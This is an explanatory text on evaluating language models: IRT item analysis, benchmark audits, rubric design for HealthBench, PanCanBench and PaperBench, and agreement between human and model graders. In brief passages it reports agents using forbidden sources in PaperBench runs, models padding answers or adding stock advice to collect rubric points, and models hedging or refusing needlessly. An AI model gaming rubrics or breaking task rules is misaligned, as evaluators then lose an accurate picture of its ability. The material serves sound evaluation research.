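The two-parameter IRT model can be fitted to a table with one row per language model and one column per item. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with 71 language models and 1,100 medical questions, 100 from each of 11 topics. To check whether the questions on each topic measured one ability, they first estimated each question's loading, which is how strongly it was related to the main pattern in the answers on that topic. They kept the questions with loadings above 0.30, which left 645 in total. Then, separately for each topic, they estimated the difficulty and discrimination of each question and the ability of each language model. They also tried fitting all the topics together with several abilities, but the results were unstable.

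To test the method, they estimated the item parameters from 57 models. They then used those parameters to estimate the ability of each of the other 14 models from 80% of the questions and to predict its answers to the rest. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time when they kept only the questions that fit the main pattern, and 81.2% when they used all 1,100. The improvement is hard to interpret, because questions that fit the pattern are easier to predict by construction. Removing questions can also narrow the test. Only 31 of the 100 questions on communication skills remained, and a doctor's communication skills may consist of several abilities.

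The IRT rankings were similar to rankings by plain accuracy. Six outside medical benchmarks had enough models in common for a comparison. The IRT ranking agreed with four of them slightly better than the accuracy ranking did, and with the other two equally well. The gain in Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, never exceeded 0.05. Counting correct answers may be good enough for a simple ranking. IRT is more useful for studying the items or comparing models that answered different items.

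The assumption that all items measure one ability can fail. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 items meant to test simple deduction. In one, Emily is a wolf, wolves are afraid of mice, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three groups according to their correct answer, such as "mouse" or "wolf". The models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, so part of the score measured that tendency.

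IRT software also normally treats test takers as independent, so related models cause the same problem as repeated runs of one chatbot. If ten variants of one model share a gap in their knowledge of drugs, the gap can distort the estimates for items about drugs. Analysts can include fewer models from each family, or check whether the results hold when they leave out one family at a time.

The population of models also changes quickly. Suppose a calculation and an obscure historical fact were equally difficult for models two years ago. Training in step-by-step reasoning could make the calculation easy for new models without helping them with the fact. Parameters estimated from the old models would then give wrong predictions for both items. A leak would also make an item's old parameters inaccurate, because the item would suddenly become easier than the others. Such items show DIF between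 older and newer models. Test makers therefore need to re-estimate the parameters regularly, and a sudden change in one item's difficulty is a reason to check for a leak.

### An audit of 41,871 items

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied IRT to all 41,871 items in 11 well-known benchmarks. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses two small neural networks. One estimates a model's ability and the other estimates four properties of an item. They are combined as

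P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, a, b and θ are discrimination, difficulty and ability. The guessing rate c is the chance that a very weak model succeeds, and d, which the researchers call feasibility, is the chance that a very strong one does. If d is 0.90, even the best possible model fails the item 10% of the time, perhaps because the question is ambiguous.

No benchmark did well on every property. TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, had the hardest items on average but also the lowest feasibility, and GPQA Diamond was similar. The researchers suggest that vague or underspecified questions lowered feasibility. They also found items with unusually high guessing rates, which they treat as a possible sign of contamination. Across the benchmarks, item difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0.

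The findings about individual items are weak because the researchers used only 12 models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form at most 4,096 patterns, so many of the 41,871 items must share a pattern. The researchers also set some answers aside for testing, which left even fewer for estimating each item's four properties. If the strong models fail an item, it may be very hard, ambiguous or wrongly keyed, and there are too few answers to show which. The formula can account for these failures with a low d instead of a high b, so the apparent lack of difficult items may partly result from the method.

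To test whether their estimates were stable, the researchers also fitted the method to random subsets of the items. The resulting estimates correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set. But the same 12 models supplied the answers each time, so this doesn't show that the estimates would hold for other models.

They also tried to build a better short test by choosing items with high Fisher information, which measures how precisely an item locates a test taker's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

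information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model that has an even chance of answering it correctly. At a 95% chance, it gives only about a fifth as much. This is why, when items were chosen by discrimination alone, the strong models all got the same score, even though the items separated them from weak models.

The 1,000 items with the most information ranked the strong models much as human voters did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.90, compared with 0.24 for the full set. These values imply that the comparison covered only seven models, which form 21 pairs, and that the 1,000 items ordered 20 of those pairs as the voters did, compared with 13 for the full set. The result is promising, but the researchers would need to repeat the comparison with models that played no part in choosing the items.

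### Publishing the answers to each item

Outsiders can do these analyses only if they can see how each model did on each item. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should publish item-level data, meaning the items, the models' responses and the scores. They have started a repository called OpenEval, which in April 2026 held over 8 million responses and more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets.

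CritPt's public scoring system reports only a total score. GPT-5.6-Sol officially scored 32% on the benchmark's 70 problems, but Ansari and colleagues, using their own solutions, scored it at 83% on 56 of them before repairing any questions. The other 14 can't explain the gap, because the model would still score 66% overall if it failed them all. The cause could be wrong official keys, a faulty scoring program or differences in how the testers ran the model. Item-level results would quickly narrow down the possibilities.

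The main objection to publishing items and answers is contamination, since they can end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that openness also helps researchers detect leaks, and that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever has access to the closed data. This is a good argument for tests that are already public, but it is less convincing for held-back items, which lose their value once a developer has trained on them.

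For those, test makers could publish the table of right and wrong answers with a number in place of each item's text. Anyone could then calculate discrimination, fit an IRT model or look for items that suddenly became easier. To find out why an item has bad statistics, people would still need to read its text, which the test makers could release when they retire the item.

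## How a rubric turns an open-ended answer into a score

Suppose the coat question has no options and asks for a reason. A customer says that a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise brings the price back to where it started. Is the customer right, and why? Answer matching can check the figure, but scoring the reason requires a rubric. The rubric's author decides in advance what a good explanation contains and how much each part is worth. Each requirement in the rubric is called a criterion.

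### Kinds of rubric

With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall judgment, such as a mark from 1 to 5. This is quick, and the grader can consider things nobody listed, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs. But a mark of 3 doesn't show what was missing, and two graders can give it for different reasons. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores several requirements separately, so readers can see where an answer lost points. However, a muddled answer can get full marks if it contains every listed point.

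In education, some rubrics reduce every criterion to a single yes-or-no question. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call these atomic in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models. Yes-or-no criteria are easier to apply than graded ones, which need a description of every level so that graders agree on what earns 2 points and what earns 3. However, an answer that just misses a requirement gets no points for it. Writers can reduce this problem by splitting the requirement into several smaller ones.

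A general rubric applies the same criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, to every question. It takes little work to write, but the grader has to know what an accurate answer would be. A question-specific rubric gives the grader that knowledge. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) wanted rubrics for *PanCanBench* that a pre-med undergraduate could apply without expert judgment. They needed 3,130 criteria for 282 questions that patients and relatives had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline.

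A grader can also compare two answers and choose the better one. This is often easier than scoring each one, especially for qualities such as style that are hard to define in criteria. But the better of two explanations may still be wrong, and a model's share of wins depends on the models it is compared with. Absolute scoring, which judges each answer against fixed criteria, lets a tester set a pass mark and compare models tested a year apart, as long as the grader stays the same.

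### Writing the criteria

The purpose comes first, because it determines what counts as a good answer. A shopper who asks about the coat mainly needs the number, while a teacher wants to know whether the pupil understands why the two changes don't cancel.

The writer then needs a mix of good, bad and unusual answers to read. Zhao and colleagues gave their rubric writers, who were doctors training in oncology, answers from four models. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), experts instead based the positive criteria on their own ideal answer before any tested model had replied, then added penalties after reading the replies. Reading model answers first can lead the writer to list what models usually say instead of what a patient needs to hear, but a writer who never reads them will miss good answers they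 hadn't thought of. It seems best for experts to write their own answer first, then read a varied set of others before finalizing the criteria.

More than one expert should list what they look for in an answer. In *PanCanBench*, two doctors independently wrote a rubric for each question, a model merged the overlapping criteria, and a third doctor decided which to keep and how many points each was worth.

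The rubric writer next splits compound requirements into separate criteria. "Says that the price is 4% lower because the rise applies to a smaller amount" contains two criteria, since an answer can get the figure right and the reason wrong. For a question about whether a vegan diet slows cancer, the *PanCanBench* rubric gives 3 points for mentioning each of three digestive problems that can affect a patient's diet, instead of 9 points for mentioning all three.

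A grader must also be able to judge each criterion from the answer and the rubric alone. In an example from Abdoli and colleagues, a criterion for whether an answer names the capital of Canada should include that the capital is Ottawa, so that the grader doesn't have to know it. If several answers are acceptable, the criterion should list them.

A criterion can contain all the facts and still be vague. One of the doctors wrote, in effect, that high-dose vitamin C has no proven benefit against cancer. Two model graders then applied this to the same answer. One gave it 0 out of 10 because the answer didn't say so, and the other gave it 10 because the answer didn't recommend vitamin C. Here is the repair, along with one for the coat question:

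| Vague criterion | What graders could disagree about | Repaired criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-dose vitamin C has no proven benefit against cancer | Whether the answer has to say this or only avoid contradicting it | The answer explicitly says that high-dose vitamin C has no proven benefit against any cancer |
| Explains the customer's mistake clearly | What the mistake is, and how clear is clear enough | The answer says that the cut and the rise are percentages of different amounts |

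Zhao and colleagues found such problems by trying the rubrics out. Whenever the two graders' total scores for an answer differed by more than 20 points out of 100, another model reworded the rubric. They also checked that large models scored at least as well as smaller ones from the same family. That check catches a badly broken rubric, but one that only rewarded long answers might still pass.

The finished rubrics still have weaknesses. The vitamin C rubric has a criterion for "recent" trials but doesn't give a date. It also requires that each study the answer mentions be identifiable from a citation, which a grader can't confirm without searching. Another criterion gives 10 points for saying that a particular version of a treatment guideline doesn't recommend vitamin C, so someone will have to revise the criterion when the guideline changes.

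### From points to a score

The usual formula for yes-or-no criteria is

score = (points earned − penalties) / maximum points

The maximum counts only the positive criteria. A rubric for the coat question could have these four criteria:

- +5: gives the final price as 4% below the original
- +3: says that the cut and the rise are percentages of different amounts
- +2: supports the figure with a correct calculation
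- −4: makes a false claim about percentages

Suppose Ana answers, "No, it ends up 4% cheaper, because 100 becomes 80 and then 96. If the shop had raised the price first, the changes would have cancelled." Her last sentence is false, because 100 would become 120 and then 96. Ana earns 5 and 2 points but loses 4 for the penalty, so her score is (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.30.

Ben writes only, "No, it's 4% cheaper." Chloe writes, "No. The rise is 20% of a smaller price, so the coat ends up cheaper than before." The table shows how the three answers score with these weights and with the weights of the figure and the reason swapped:

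| Answer | Figure 5, reason 3 | Figure 3, reason 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: figure, calculation and a false claim | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ben: figure only | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chloe: reason only | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Ben beats Chloe with the original weights but loses with the swapped ones, even though the grader's verdicts on the criteria are the same. Neither set of weights is wrong, since the original suits a shopper and the swapped one suits a teacher. The size of the penalty also matters. Ana ties with Chloe under the original weights, but would finish ahead with a penalty of 3 and behind with a penalty of 5.

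Overlapping criteria unintentionally change the weights. Abdoli and colleagues tell their experts not to penalize the same error twice, but one of their published examples seems to do so. The question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. Meta's Muse Spark missed the 5 points available for discussing only those two notes. It also received penalties of 5 and 4 points for giving wrong names for the 100,000 and 50,000 dinar amounts, which the question hadn't asked about. It met none of the positive criteria, worth 37 points in total, and its penalties totaled 26, so it scored −26/37, or −70%.

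Adding penalties for the errors an expert finds in each answer catches mistakes that no fixed list would include. But it also makes the score depend on how carefully the expert reads, so a model whose answers are read more carefully will score lower.

### Errors that should fail an answer

When a score is a simple sum, points earned elsewhere can make up for a dangerous mistake. The positive criteria in the vitamin C rubric add up to 44 points, and *PanCanBench* allows penalties of up to 10. Suppose the rubric had a 10-point penalty for telling patients to stop chemotherapy and take vitamin C instead. An answer that gave this advice but met all the other criteria would still score 34/44, or 77%. The same penalty would lower the percentage even less in a longer rubric with more positive points.

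The alternative is a gate, a requirement that sets the whole score to zero if the answer fails it. Gates suit errors that make an answer unusable whatever else it contains, such as a fatal dose or an invented court case. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a medical test for AI agents in which a run succeeds only if it passes both a program's checks and a rubric.

A gate also increases the effect of a grading error on the score. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of sound answers at each gate, and these errors are independent, a rubric with five gates will fail almost 10% of sound answers. It is therefore better to have few gates, define them narrowly and have a person confirm each failure. Testers can also report both the average score and the share of answers that failed a gate, so readers can tell a model that is usually mediocre from one that is usually excellent but occasionally dangerous.

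### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message for the tested model to answer. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for the version maintained by the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation project, says that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. According to TechRound's *What Is OpenAI HealthBench*, the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. In OpenAI's setup, GPT-4.1 judges whether the reply meets each criterion.

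About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% responding to the context (for instance, by asking for missing information), 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

In an example from Inspect Evals, a woman with diabetes is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar, and her doctor wants her to start insulin. A model's reply earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to ask her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The maximum is 22, so a reply that meets every other criterion but invents clinical information scores 14/22, or 0.64. A reply whose only fault is ignoring her fear of needles scores 16/22, or 0.73.

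Dividing by each rubric's maximum gives every conversation equal weight in the average, and it makes a 5-point criterion count for more in a short rubric than in a long one. A single conversation can have a negative score, because only the final average has a floor of 0. If a model scores 1.0 on one conversation and −0.4 on another, its average is 0.30, but it would be 0.50 if each conversation had a floor of 0.

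Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13. Those who could use replies from April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). The low score for physicians without AI is probably a poor measure of their medical knowledge, because a busy doctor writes a few sentences with the most important advice, while the rubric gives higher scores to replies that cover more points.

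Scores also depend heavily on the choice of criteria and conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, and HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult conversations. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the same model scored 94.7 out of 100 on Consensus, 51.4 on the full test and 22.9 on Hard. A score of 51 on the full test therefore doesn't mean that about half of the model's replies were bad.

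*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reasons for their weights, so different conversations may follow different standards. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. That makes the medical content easier to defend, but guidelines contain little advice on how to answer a frightened patient. A simple way to test how much the weights matter is to rescore the replies with equal weights and see whether the models' ranking changes.

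In April 2026, OpenAI followed with HealthBench Professional, a test of how models answer clinicians' questions. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test, reports that 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed to it. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a final stage settled any ambiguities. The team kept 525 of 15,079 candidate examples and deliberately included more of the difficult ones. About a third come from physicians who were trying to make the model fail. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-5.4 grades the replies, and the main comparisons average the scores of eight replies per task.

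This time, the physicians in the comparison group were specialists in the relevant field. They had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI:

| Task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on patient care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

The largest gap is in writing and documentation, where plain GPT-5.4 was hardly better than the physicians, so the product's setup must account for most of its lead there. That setup may produce more useful documents, or just documents that meet more of the rubric criteria. OpenMFM also warns that physicians rated difficulty using OpenAI's models, which could distort comparisons with other companies' models.

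### PaperBench's weighted tree

Some tasks are too large for a flat list of criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, which meant writing the code, running the experiments and getting the published results. Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the replicated paper's authors checked and corrected it. This took several weeks per paper. The agents never see the rubric, so they have to work out from the paper what matters.

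Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, which branches into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller parts. The engineers stopped dividing when an expert could check a requirement in under 15 minutes. These final requirements, called leaves, are yes-or-no criteria, and there are 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Every part also has a weight that reflects its importance compared with the others on the same branch. Its score is the weighted average of the parts below it:

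score of a part = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of each smaller part and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a paper has a new method (weight 3) and a comparison with an old one (weight 1). The method has three leaves: the code is correct (weight 2), it ran (weight 1) and the results match the paper's (weight 1). An agent that writes correct code and runs it but gets different results scores 3/4 on the method. If it scores 1/2 on the comparison, its total is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5)/4, or about 0.69.

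Unlike a flat list, a tree lets a rubric go into more detail on one part without making that part count for more, because the leaves share the weight of the part they belong to. In a flat list, splitting the 2-point criterion "the code is correct" into ten criteria worth 2 points each would make it count ten times as much. One of the 20 rubrics has 1,963 leaves and another has 69, but each paper counts for a twentieth of the final average.

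The three leaves in the example correspond to PaperBench's three types of criterion. Only 566 of the 8,316 leaves, about 7%, check whether results match. The rest give partial credit for writing code and running it, so that scores can rise gradually as agents improve. But a score of 0.4 doesn't show whether the agent replicated any results. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full test but 43.4% on a version that counts only the code. Reporting the three types separately would help.

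PaperBench also gives a submission zero on every leaf about running code or matching results if it lacks a script that reruns its experiments. An agent that uses a forbidden source, such as the authors' own code, gets zero for the whole paper. A program searches the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and people review what it finds. The reviewers disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the tree doesn't state which requirements depend on which others, and that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid. Designers of later replication tests have tried to avoid the weeks of work per paper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), for example, uses a program to generate a rubric for each of its 310 tasks, which raises the separate question of how good such rubrics are.

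### What a rubric for models has to add

Pupils in an exam have limited time and get tired of writing by hand, so teachers rarely need a rule against overlong answers. A model can easily add ten more paragraphs, each giving it another chance to meet a criterion. Zhao and colleagues think Claude models did worse on their test than other companies' proprietary models mainly because Claude's answers were short.

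OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (characters − 2,000) / 500

It estimated k by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness. On a scale of 0 to 100, k is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.1 Instant had a raw HealthBench score of 50.8 with answers averaging 2,208 characters, and GPT-5.3 Instant had 47.9 with answers averaging 1,724. After the adjustment, both scored 49.6, so the older model's lead was due to its longer answers.

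This correction is useful for typical answers, but it has limits. Other companies' models may gain more or less from extra length than OpenAI's. The formula also adds points to short answers. If it has no lower limit, an empty reply would get about 12 points on HealthBench and 16 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant scored only 20. It also treats extra text the same whether it is useful or padding. A rubric can target padding directly. Abdoli and colleagues, for instance, took 2 points off an answer for ending with an offer nobody had asked for.

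Models also write false statements as fluently as true ones. A rubric can penalize the errors its writer expects, but a model can make others. In one answer on pancreatic cancer, a small Llama model called a chemotherapy drug a targeted therapy, which is a different kind of treatment. Of the 22 models in *PanCanBench*, OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but it made factual errors more often than the other OpenAI models. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked facts separately. They split each answer into single claims, had two models with web search judge each claim, and counted a claim as false only if both rejected it. A rubric for long answers needs a check like this, or at least a general criterion that penalizes any important false claim.

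Unnecessary hedging is harder to handle, because caution is sometimes right. *PanCanBench* publishes three sample rubrics, and in each, 22% to 23% of the points are for telling the patient to talk to an oncologist or another specialist. That is good advice, but a model that adds the same sentence to every reply will earn those points without knowing anything about the question. A better rubric would reward saying what the patient should ask the oncologist. When the question has a definite answer, the rubric can penalize a reply that hedges instead of answering, such as one that says the coat "may or may not" be cheaper.

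Refusals need their own rule too. A model that declines to answer meets no positive criteria but usually incurs no penalties, so it scores 0. On the question about Iraqi banknotes, a refusal would have scored higher than Muse Spark's −70%. The tester may want this, for the same reasons as with abstention penalties on short questions, but should state it in the rubric. The rubric should also distinguish refusing needlessly from holding off on an answer for a good reason. For example, HealthBench has 594 conversations that test whether the model notices missing information and asks for it.

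Finally, a model may use a correct method that the rubric's author didn't foresee. For the coat question, it could multiply 0.8 by 1.2 and get 0.96. If the 2-point criterion required "an example with a starting price of 100", this correct answer would lose points. A teacher grading pupils' answers can recognize a good unexpected method and give credit, but a model grader with a strict rubric may not. PaperBench sometimes prescribes a method in detail, down to dividing a number's range into 32 steps, because the task is to replicate what the paper did. For most other tasks, criteria should describe the result and accept any valid way of reaching it. The grader can also flag answers that seem right but fail a criterion. If an expert agrees that a flagged answer is right, the author should change the criterion and rescore every model's answers.

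## Whether graders applying a rubric agree

Suppose two teachers mark answers to the coat question with the same rubric. A pupil writes, "The second 20% is 20% of less money." One teacher accepts this as saying that the cut and the rise are percentages of different amounts, and the other doesn't. If this happens often, a pupil's score depends on who marks the answer.

When models grade as well as people, there are four kinds of consistency to check: between people, between a person and a model, between models, and between one grader's verdicts on the same answer at different times. Graders can have one kind without another. For example, a model that passes every answer always agrees with itself and with any other model that does the same, but it disagrees with a person who fails an answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which clarifying a rubric without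 using any human grades made model graders agree more with one another but not with people.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers that get the same verdict from both graders. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First grader passes | 82 | 8 |
| First grader fails | 8 | 2 |

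They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's κ, like Scott's π, corrects the observed agreement (Pₒ) for the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ):

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.11

κ is low because each grader failed ten answers, but only two of those were failed by both. If each had passed 50 answers and the two graders had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.68.

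κ suits yes-or-no criteria and other categories without an order. It becomes unstable when nearly all answers get the same verdict. In the example, three more shared failures would raise κ from 0.11 to 0.44. It therefore helps to publish the whole table, or at least percent agreement and each grader's pass rate along with κ.

On a scale from 0 to 4, ordinary κ treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 0 against a 4. Weighted κ penalizes large gaps more, usually by squaring them:

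weighted κ = 1 − D / Dₑ

D is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks for the same answer. Dₑ is the average squared difference when each of one grader's marks is paired with every one of the other's. If D is 0.5 and Dₑ is 2, weighted κ is 0.75.

For total scores, or for more than two graders, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). The version that requires graders to give the same score, not just the same ranking, is

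ICC = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²g + σ²ᵣ)

Here σ²ₐ is the variance from real differences between answers, σ²g is the variance from some graders being stricter than others, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. If one grader gives three answers 60, 70 and 80 points and another gives them 50, 60 and 70, their scores have a correlation of 1. The ICC is only 100 / (100 + 50 + 0), or 0.67, because the second grader is stricter.

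The ICC also falls when the answers are all about equally good. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations graded one another's answers to Taiwanese exam questions. The ICC was 0.47 on six questions with little or no published scoring guidance, compared with more than 0.94 on the rest. But the gap between the most generous and the strictest grader of an answer averaged 8% of full marks on those six questions, about the same as on questions with detailed rubrics. The ICC was low because the graders gave all the answers to the six questions similar marks. The average gap in points is worth reporting too, since it doesn't depend on how varied the answers are.

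Graders can also agree on an overall score but disagree about the criteria. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the same conversations from 1 to 5 and came within one point of each other 85.8% of the time, but they rarely agreed on which faults the conversations contained. Anyone who uses the criteria to explain a score therefore needs agreement figures for each criterion.

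### GDPval's automated grader

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how experts compared models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also trained a grader based on GPT-5. They scored a verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's was better, and measured agreement as

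agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

The automated grader's verdicts agreed with experts' 65.7% of the time on a public set of 220 tasks, excluding 12 that it couldn't grade reliably. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

Describing the grader as within five points of human agreement, as Patwardhan and colleagues do, makes it look better than it is. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and all graders make independent mistakes. Experts who agree with each other 70.8% of the time would then be right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time would be right about 74% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with the experts about 82% of the time under the same assumptions, so the experts' agreement with each other isn't an upper limit on a model's agreement with them.

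The paper didn't report κ because the verdicts are ordered, but weighted κ handles ordered verdicts. With penalties proportional to the gap between verdicts, it is the agreement defined above, corrected for chance. The correction matters because chance agreement differs between models. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's 12.5% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5. If we ignore ties, random verdicts with these frequencies would agree 78% of the time for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-5. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, which the paper attributes to their work being easier to tell from a professional's. The grader agreed less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, possibly because it favored models from its own family. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

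*MKA* (2026), another test of professional tasks, uses the same formula for yes-or-no criteria. Its grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time (κ = 0.91), and people agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Agreement between people was higher than in GDPval by just as much as agreement with the grader was, so a better grader can't be the main reason for the difference. *MKA*'s criteria concern things like computed values and required fields, while GDPval's experts also considered style and relevance.

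Experts who share a field can also agree closely or poorly. Three people who marked Linux exams for *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) had an ICC of 0.95. For *SteuerLLM* (2026), three people with a background in tax law graded 20 statements from answers about German tax. Their ICC was 0.37, and they were unanimous on only three of the statements.

### When people agree but models don't

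Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, tested whether model graders do well wherever human graders agree. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers. All the studies used the same ten questions and measured agreement with human scores by weighted κ. Hardy then fitted a regression that accounted for differences between models, studies and training methods.

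How closely people agreed when scoring a question didn't predict how closely models agreed with them. The estimated coefficient was 0.00 (95% interval −0.27 to 0.28), where 1 would mean that the two kinds of agreement rise together one for one. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for models to score. Models did worse on reading questions than on science questions, probably because they had to interpret a child's meaning instead of looking for particular facts.

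Ten questions are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the *MKA* and GDPval results suggest that there is one across very different kinds of task. The newest GPT model Hardy discusses is GPT-4.1, so the results are also weak evidence of how well current models score answers. They are still a good reason to check a model grader on each question, because two teachers may agree closely only because they can read misspelled and half-finished sentences, which a model may not be able to do.

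### Where the variation comes from

Generalizability theory, which psychometricians developed in the 1960s and 1970s, splits the variance in scores among its sources. Researchers can use it to work out how to make scores more dependable, whereas percent agreement and κ only measure how far graders agree. They have several graders score the same answers, preferably more than once, and estimate how much of the variance comes from differences between the answers, from some graders being stricter than others, from graders ranking the answers differently, and from the same grader scoring the same answer differently on different occasions.

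Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| Some models being stricter than others | 16.7% |
| Models ranking essays or topics differently | 15.3% |
| Differences between repeats by the same model | 7.8% |

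These shares can predict the reliability of other designs. With n models that each grade an essay r times,

reliability = 60.2 / (60.2 + (16.7 + 15.3)/n + 7.8/(n × r))

If only the ranking of the essays matters, the 16.7 drops out, because a strict model lowers every essay's score equally. The formula gives these results:

| Design | Reliability of scores | Reliability of ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
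| One model, one run | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One model, five runs | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Five models, one run each | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Scoring an answer five times with one model makes the average barely more dependable, because the model's strictness and preferences carry over to every run. Scoring it once with each of five models makes the average much more dependable for the same number of calls, but only as an estimate of the average score similar models would give. Each model's scores correlated with human scores at just 0.47 to 0.56, and 11 of the 12 models were stricter than people.

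Scores also vary with the wording of the grader's instructions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated scores. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a reliability of about 0.93, but this fell to 0.74 when variation across other suitable models and prompts also counted as error. Using two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88, while using one model with four prompts raised it to 0.84. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence of how real graders behave.

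Most benchmarks compare models, not individual answers, so the choice of questions is also a source of error. Suppose the variance from models finding different questions hard is 100, the variance from graders favoring different models is 0.5, and the remaining variance is 50. With 50 questions and one grader, the error variance in a model's average score is 100/50 + 0.5 + 50/50 = 3.5, which is large if the true variance between the models' averages is 4. Adding a second grader lowers the error variance to 2.75, while doubling the number of questions instead lowers it to 2. Both changes double the number of grading calls, so adding questions is the better use of money here, unless rubrics are expensive to write. The same method can show whether a rubric needs more criteria.

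### Strict and lenient graders

Generalizability theory describes graders as a group. To find out which graders are strict and adjust for it, psychometricians use the many-facet Rasch model, an extension of the Rasch model for test items:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that an answer gets mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets the mark just below. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard the criterion is to meet, λ is the grader's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to move up to mark k. Analysts can add a term for the question's difficulty. For a yes-or-no criterion with θ = 1 and the other terms at 0, the answer passes 73% of the time. If the grader is stricter, with λ = 1, it passes 50% of the time.

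Estimating each grader's severity makes answers marked by different graders comparable, provided the graders have marked some of the same answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model to ratings of summaries, separately for people and for language models. The standard version of the model assumes that all graders are equally consistent, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, so it can't properly describe an erratic grader. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit as information about the graders, the items or the construct, instead of changing the model until it fits.

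The graders in Sunkavalli's study differed most in severity. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation. The human scores are a rough standard because they came from websites that correct practice essays, but the 219-point gap between the two models doesn't depend on them. On a set of English essays scored by two trained human raters, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

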